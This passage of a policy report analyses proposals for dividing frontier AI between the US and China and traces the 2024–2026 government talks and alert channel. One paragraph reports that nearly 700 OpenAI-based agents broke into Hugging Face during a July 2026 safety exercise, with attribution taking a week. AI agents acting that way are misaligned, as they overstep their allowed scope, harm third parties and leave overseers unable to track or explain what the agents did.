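The most specific offer is in MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", published by Forethought. A country that does not join but stops training frontier models would count as "in good standing" and receive four things:

- It could buy cheap but restricted access to models that the project had decided to open to outsiders.
- It could trade in AI products, including new products that AI had developed.
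- Members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty.
- It would receive a share of the reserved 10% of the project's equity, without having to invest.

The draft treaty also promises "a fair share of newly-valuable resources" but defines neither "fair share" nor "newly-valuable resources". Countries not in good standing would get none of this and would lose all AI-related trade.

The right to buy advanced chips, from the H100 up, is listed only as a benefit of membership. A country in good standing that was not a member would therefore depend on models running in other countries' data centres.

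Deciding whether a country is in good standing takes two thirds of the votes. The draft does not specify whether the vote is needed to grant the status or to remove it. The United States, with 52% of the votes, could stop a rival from gaining the status in the first case or a friend from losing it in the second.

Suppose that all 193 UN members, including the nine founders, share the reserved equity, half of it equally and half by population. If they have 8.2 billion people in total and the project pays out $1 trillion in profits each year, Nauru and India would receive:

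| | Nauru | India |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 12,000 | 1.46 billion |
| Share from the equal half | 0.026% | 0.026% |
| Share from the population half | almost nothing | 0.890% |
| Total share of the equity | 0.026% | 0.916% |
| Annual income | $259 million | $9.2 billion |
| Income per person | about $21,600 | about $6.30 |

If the founders did not take part in this pool, India's share would rise only to about 1%. The payment would probably exceed Nauru's current GDP, but would be about 0.2% of India's. The formula therefore gives the most, relative to GDP, to very small states, which could not build frontier AI anyway. Their support might make the project more legitimate but would do little to slow the race.

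MacAskill has not revised these terms since January 2026 and does not currently plan to take the research further.

### Why a close follower would refuse

China's restraint would matter most, but it would receive about 0.9% of the equity. Suppose Beijing thinks racing would give it a 20% chance of getting half the world's AI profits, and would cost it the equivalent of 3% of the world total. Racing would then have an expected value of 7% of the total, almost eight times the equity on offer. If Beijing put its chance at only 5%, racing would have a negative expected value and even a small payment would look attractive.

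This calculation leaves out trade, safety and military power. Fear of losing AI-related trade might persuade Beijing to accept, while fear of military inferiority would push it toward refusing. But the calculation still explains why Aschenbrenner wants to wait until the rival has almost no chance of winning.

Restricted access is also worth less when good models are free. A country can already download open-weight models that trail the best private ones by a few months, so the leader can offer only a few months' advantage. The offer would be worth more if China stopped publishing its models, but the leader would probably need China's agreement for that.

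Waiting to make the offer also creates a problem, because the follower may prefer to race or to sabotage the leader before the outcome is clear, and the leader has less reason to share access and profits afterwards. Aschenbrenner gives the danger of sabotage as a reason to make the offer, but his deal still has to come after the follower has given up hope of winning and while the leader still needs its consent.

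Nuclear weapons could lengthen that interval. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, argues that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a rival's whole arsenal, partly because states can isolate their command systems from outside networks. If so, China could still punish the leading state for breaking a promise not to interfere, but it would also be under less pressure to accept a poor deal.

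### Access that the leader can withdraw

The follower also worries that it will give up its own programme and then lose what it got in return. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur nuclear power station for 30 years. In 1978 Congress made such exports conditional on inspections of all the buyer's nuclear sites, which India refused. American supplies ended, and France took over in 1982. The suspension of foreigners' access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 was much quicker. A state that had closed its own laboratories might need years to rebuild them.

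Some American think tanks see this dependence as an advantage. CNAS (2025) recommends helping other countries get useful AI applications, partly "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes that Washington use chips as leverage in deals with countries courted by both sides. Either policy could work, but buyer countries that read such advice have reason to keep their own programmes.

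A promise not to use a decisive lead is even harder to guarantee. In 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders when it agreed to give up the roughly 1,900 strategic warheads on its soil. Ukraine may never have been able to launch them, but it lost whatever protection they could have provided. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. As in Fearon's commitment problem, the promise did not hold once the stronger party wanted to break it.

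### Equity, hardware and smaller steps

Equity would give the follower a reason to want the leader's project to succeed. With a 0.9% stake in a project earning $1 trillion a year in profits, China would lose about $9 billion a year by disabling it, a small loss compared with a threat to its security. With a 20% stake, it would lose $200 billion a year. However, the leader could freeze the shares, just as it could cut off access, so equity does more to discourage sabotage by the follower than to stop the leader from breaking the agreement.

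The follower is better protected if the hardware is on its own territory. If it held enough chips to run existing models for two years, it would have time to find another supplier or restart its own programme. O'Keefe warns, however, that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights. Chips that need regular permission from the leader would prevent this, but they would also let the leader cut the follower off.

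Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a uranium reserve in Kazakhstan, about enough to fill one large power reactor, for countries that lose their supplier for political reasons. An AI equivalent could be a data centre in a third country that ran approved models for anyone whose access had been cut off. It would need new chips and models regularly, and its host would have to resist pressure from the leading AI power.

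Staged concessions limit how much either side can lose at once. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze the reactor that made its plutonium, and the United States and its partners promised two power reactors by about 2003 and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first was finished. By 2002 the builders had barely begun the foundations. The United States then accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea restarted its reactor, ending a freeze that had lasted eight years, and tested a bomb in 2006.

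AI would leave less time for such steps. Suppose the leader delivers 10,000 chips every three months while the follower suspends frontier training, but the leader stops deliveries after the third. The follower keeps 30,000 chips but has lost nine months. If it was seven months behind at the start and the leader kept training, it is now about sixteen months behind. To make the exchange fair, the leader would have to slow down too. Amodei now supports slowing down, but he would deny China the chips.

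## What Washington and Beijing have agreed and refused

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered the other access, profits or chips in return for restraint. Their official talks on AI began in 2024 and have dealt mainly with accidents and misuse. So far, the two governments have mostly agreed to continue the talks.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists American officials from the White House and the State and Commerce departments, and Chinese officials from the foreign ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office and four bodies responsible for science, economic planning, the internet and industry.

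Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* blames the poor results on Washington sending technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, which led the discussion to drift towards politics and trade. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, recalls in Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026) that the Chinese side was not interested in negotiating in good faith about shared risks and cared most about catching up. His own government was a party to the talks, but in both accounts the two delegations wanted to discuss different things.

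In Lima that November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (Malay Mail, 2026). The White House included this in its published account of the meeting. The promise required little of either side, since neither had announced any plan to let AI make that decision, and it included no way to check compliance.

### Beijing, May 2026

Little more happened until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A month earlier, Anthropic had decided not to release its Mythos Preview model to the public because it was so good at hacking. Tech Times reports that the model found nearly 300 flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with about 20 for an earlier Anthropic model. On the flight home from Beijing, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked which ones, he said "the guardrails that we talk about all the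 time".

Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced that the U.S. and Chinese leaders had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. The White House had not yet formally announced anything, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

The two governments also explained the talks differently. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that Washington could hold them "because we are in the lead". Guo spoke of two major AI powers with a common responsibility. Bessent's argument works only while the United States is ahead, whereas Guo assumed that the two countries are roughly equal.

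### September: a dialogue and an alert channel

Bessent met his Chinese counterpart in New York a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. He said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). But on 24 September, before meeting Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xi then publicly called for AI that is "always under human control" while at the White House.

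The White House fact sheet on Xi's visit, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another session by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese release, in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), contains the same three points. The White House claims that the leaders agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese release uses "artificial intelligence" instead.

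Neither text defines an incident. Specialists who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, differed on what would count as one. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent got into a Chinese university's private files and damaged nothing, Washington would have to report it under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's.

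Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, pointed out that most governments have no AI department, so officials do not know whom to contact in the other country.

Bessent described a somewhat broader agenda in a speech prepared for 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences.

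Liu Chong, of a Chinese state think tank, thinks cooperation does not require either side to share model parameters (the weights). That is right for everything on Bessent's list. A laboratory can explain how it tests whether a model will help someone make a pathogen without handing over the model. But most of the proposals to divide or limit AI would require more access than that. To check a limit on training runs, for example, inspectors would need to see what a data centre was computing, even if they never copied the resulting model.

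### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Over the next two days, four different versions of what they had agreed about AI came out:

| Source | Date | Version | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's readout | 19 November | Xi said the two countries should work together against AI risks and keep AI under human control | written |
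| Trump, to NBC | 19 November | both leaders thought that some restrictions, at least minimal ones, would be good | interview |
| Trump, at the White House | 20 November | he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" | press conference |
| Bessent, to CNBC | 20 November | both leaders agreed that a human must be involved in major military operations | interview |

China's readout, published by the state news agency Xinhua, does not mention military decisions or guardrails. It presents human control as something Xi called for, not as a joint commitment. It reports that Trump wanted more cooperation on super intelligence, among other subjects, and that the two sides would draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The United States had not published its own account by 20 November, according to Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times.

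The evidence for the military agreement is therefore Bessent's account. He is a good witness because he was in the room, but he described the agreement in two ways in the same interview. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation" should start without a human. If a commander ordered an attack and the drones chose their own targets, that would break the broader rule but not the narrower one.

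VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirms that the agreement was not in any written statement from the talks. The leaders did issue a written declaration on nuclear risks that day, together with Vladimir Putin. As of late November, neither Washington nor Beijing had explained how the military agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

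Even the broader rule might not change much. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments specify which decisions humans must make. An officer given ten seconds to approve a hundred targets is "involved" only formally. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more weapons than the Lima one but is vaguer, and only one side has described it.

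The "minimum guardrails" are weaker still. When NBC asked Trump what he meant by a minimum, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions (張, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, 2026). The same day, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported the two leaders' shared opinion that some limits would be good as an agreement to establish them. Trump himself went further on 20 November, announcing that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report.

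In Shenzhen, Trump had also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His later announcement is consistent with that if he accepts rules that he and Xi make themselves and rejects rules that others make for them. The announcement is still a change from September, when he wanted to leave AI as it was.

China's readout does not mention the AI dialogue session that was due that month. The alert channel was still agreed only in principle, and its scope was unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

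### What each side refuses

Trump explained after the September summit why he would not share American AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the lead at a year or more, longer than the four to eight months that public tests suggest. He may have been counting models that American companies had not released.

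Washington will not negotiate over its best chips either. Greer called them "the crown jewels of American technology" in September and said they had not been part of the talks, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*. In November Trump said China should get only "older chips" and that he could accept selling it none, though he recognised China would then make its own.

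Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly with Beijing while keeping its own technological advantage. He is quoted in the state-run Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), but American officials have described their policy in much the same way.

Beijing's main objection is to the export controls. Its foreign and commerce ministries opposed the remote-access rule that the United States issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China also objects in principle to a few countries controlling AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that monopolies and barriers would leave the technology to a handful of countries and companies, according to TRT Global's *Çin süni intellektin inkişafı və təhlükəsizliyinə dair qlobal konsensus yaradılmasına çağırıb*. He also called the shortage of computing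 power and chips a bottleneck.

Li was asking for open access rather than a fixed share. Open access would suit a country with good open-weight models and too few chips. Taken literally, his principle would also rule out a deal in which China and the United States divided AI between themselves. China has been no more forthcoming than Washington about its own programme. Its published results from September and November contain no offer to limit training or admit foreign inspectors.

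Each of the six proposals would require at least one government to give up a position it has taken in public:

| Proposal | What it would require | Position in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Spheres of influence | each power leaves some countries to the other | Washington wants its systems to be the world's default |
| Fixed shares of compute | China gets many more advanced chips | Trump would sell China older chips or none |
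| International zones | American companies build or move data centres abroad | Trump says he will not allow them to build abroad |
| Joint project | the United States shares its best models | Trump is "not looking to open it up" |
| Joint veto | the United States lets China delay its training runs | Trump refuses to put on the "brakes" |
| Access in return for restraint | China stops building frontier AI | Li rejects a world in which a few countries own AI |

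Some of these positions may be less firm than they sound. Trump announced the ban on foreign data centres in passing, without saying how it would work, and it would conflict with his deal for American companies to help run the Abu Dhabi campus. He changed his mind about guardrails within two months, so he could change it about other things. For now, though, he describes AI as a contest with one prize, saying "Whoever wins SI wins" on 20 November.

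### Obstacles at home

Even if both presidents wanted to divide influence over frontier AI, they would have trouble doing it. Private companies own most American compute, and the government depends on them even to learn of a serious incident. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report such incidents.

In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ended on 13 July, but the company did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been in China, Washington might have been unable to explain the attack to Beijing for a week after it ended.

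The Trump administration is divided too. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has favoured selling chips to China. Bessent is more hawkish on China but has supported modest, voluntary safeguards for AI. Bessent leads the dialogue, but Lutnick's department contains the bureau that licenses chip exports and CAISI, which tests models. So Bessent could promise Beijing very little on either subject without Lutnick's cooperation. He played down their differences in November and said everyone was following the president's instructions.

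Security agencies have their own reasons to resist. A useful warning about a runaway agent would explain how it got in, and American or Chinese intelligence might want to keep that method for itself. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

Congress is likely to make sharing chips harder from January, when the members elected in November take their seats. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that Democrats were signalling a push for stricter export controls. Some Democrats would also welcome limits on AI itself, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. Congress might therefore be more open to a joint halt than to dividing compute, since a halt would not send China any chips.

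A formal treaty would need the votes of two thirds of the senators present. A president can avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, but the next president can abandon it just as easily. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did not go through the Senate as a treaty, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Trump has about two years left in office, so Beijing would have to consider whether his successor would keep delivering chips or honouring a limit. A change of government has already set back the AI talks, and two years after Geneva the two sides were starting again with basic questions. Before the September talks, Triolo expected them to discuss what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

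Outsiders can see much less of the disagreements inside the Chinese government than of those in Washington. That makes it hard to tell which ministry would decide, or whether the officials negotiating could speak for the army and the security services.

### How far an alert channel could lead

McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes both reluctant to accept limits. Melanie Sisson of Brookings does not expect a breakthrough either, but she thinks even a small agreement could lead to more.

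The Cold War offers some support for Sisson. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and on a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. In September 1971 they promised to warn each other of nuclear accidents, and in May 1972 they signed their first agreements limiting strategic weapons. But the hotline probably did not bring about the test ban, since both followed the fright of the Cuban missile crisis. The accident agreement came out of the same negotiations as the weapons limits. So they made small agreements alongside large ones when they already wanted both.

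China's record with hotlines is less encouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel for AI incidents could fail the same way, because a government is least willing to talk when it is embarrassed or angry.

An alert channel could stop Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not solve the problem that makes a division so hard, which is that neither government can easily believe the other's promise to restrain itself. In Powell's model, a shift in power can lead to war even when both sides have complete information.

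The channel would still require some of the same arrangements as a limit on training. Companies would have to report to their governments, the governments would have to agree on definitions, and each would need technical staff whom the other side trusted enough to call. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects the process to take at least one to two years and lead to several narrow channels, not a single arms control treaty. It suggests starting with risks that both sides already recognise, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at a leading Beijing university, would also begin with misuse by people outside government. Neither country gains when a criminal gang uses AI to attack a hospital, so they can work on such misuse without settling who is ahead.

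McGuire's estimate is probably right for chips and models, because controls on them have recently been tightening. It may be too pessimistic about safety. He argued in May that Beijing's main interest in any dialogue was access to chips, but in its Shenzhen readout China called for cooperation on AI risks without mentioning the chip restrictions. If Beijing keeps the two subjects separate, the governments could make progress on incidents and testing while they still disagree about exports. Sun Chenghao, of the same Tsinghua centre, suggests judging the summits by whether the leaders' agreements become working arrangements. For the alert channel, that would mean a named office in each capital, a written threshold and a test call.
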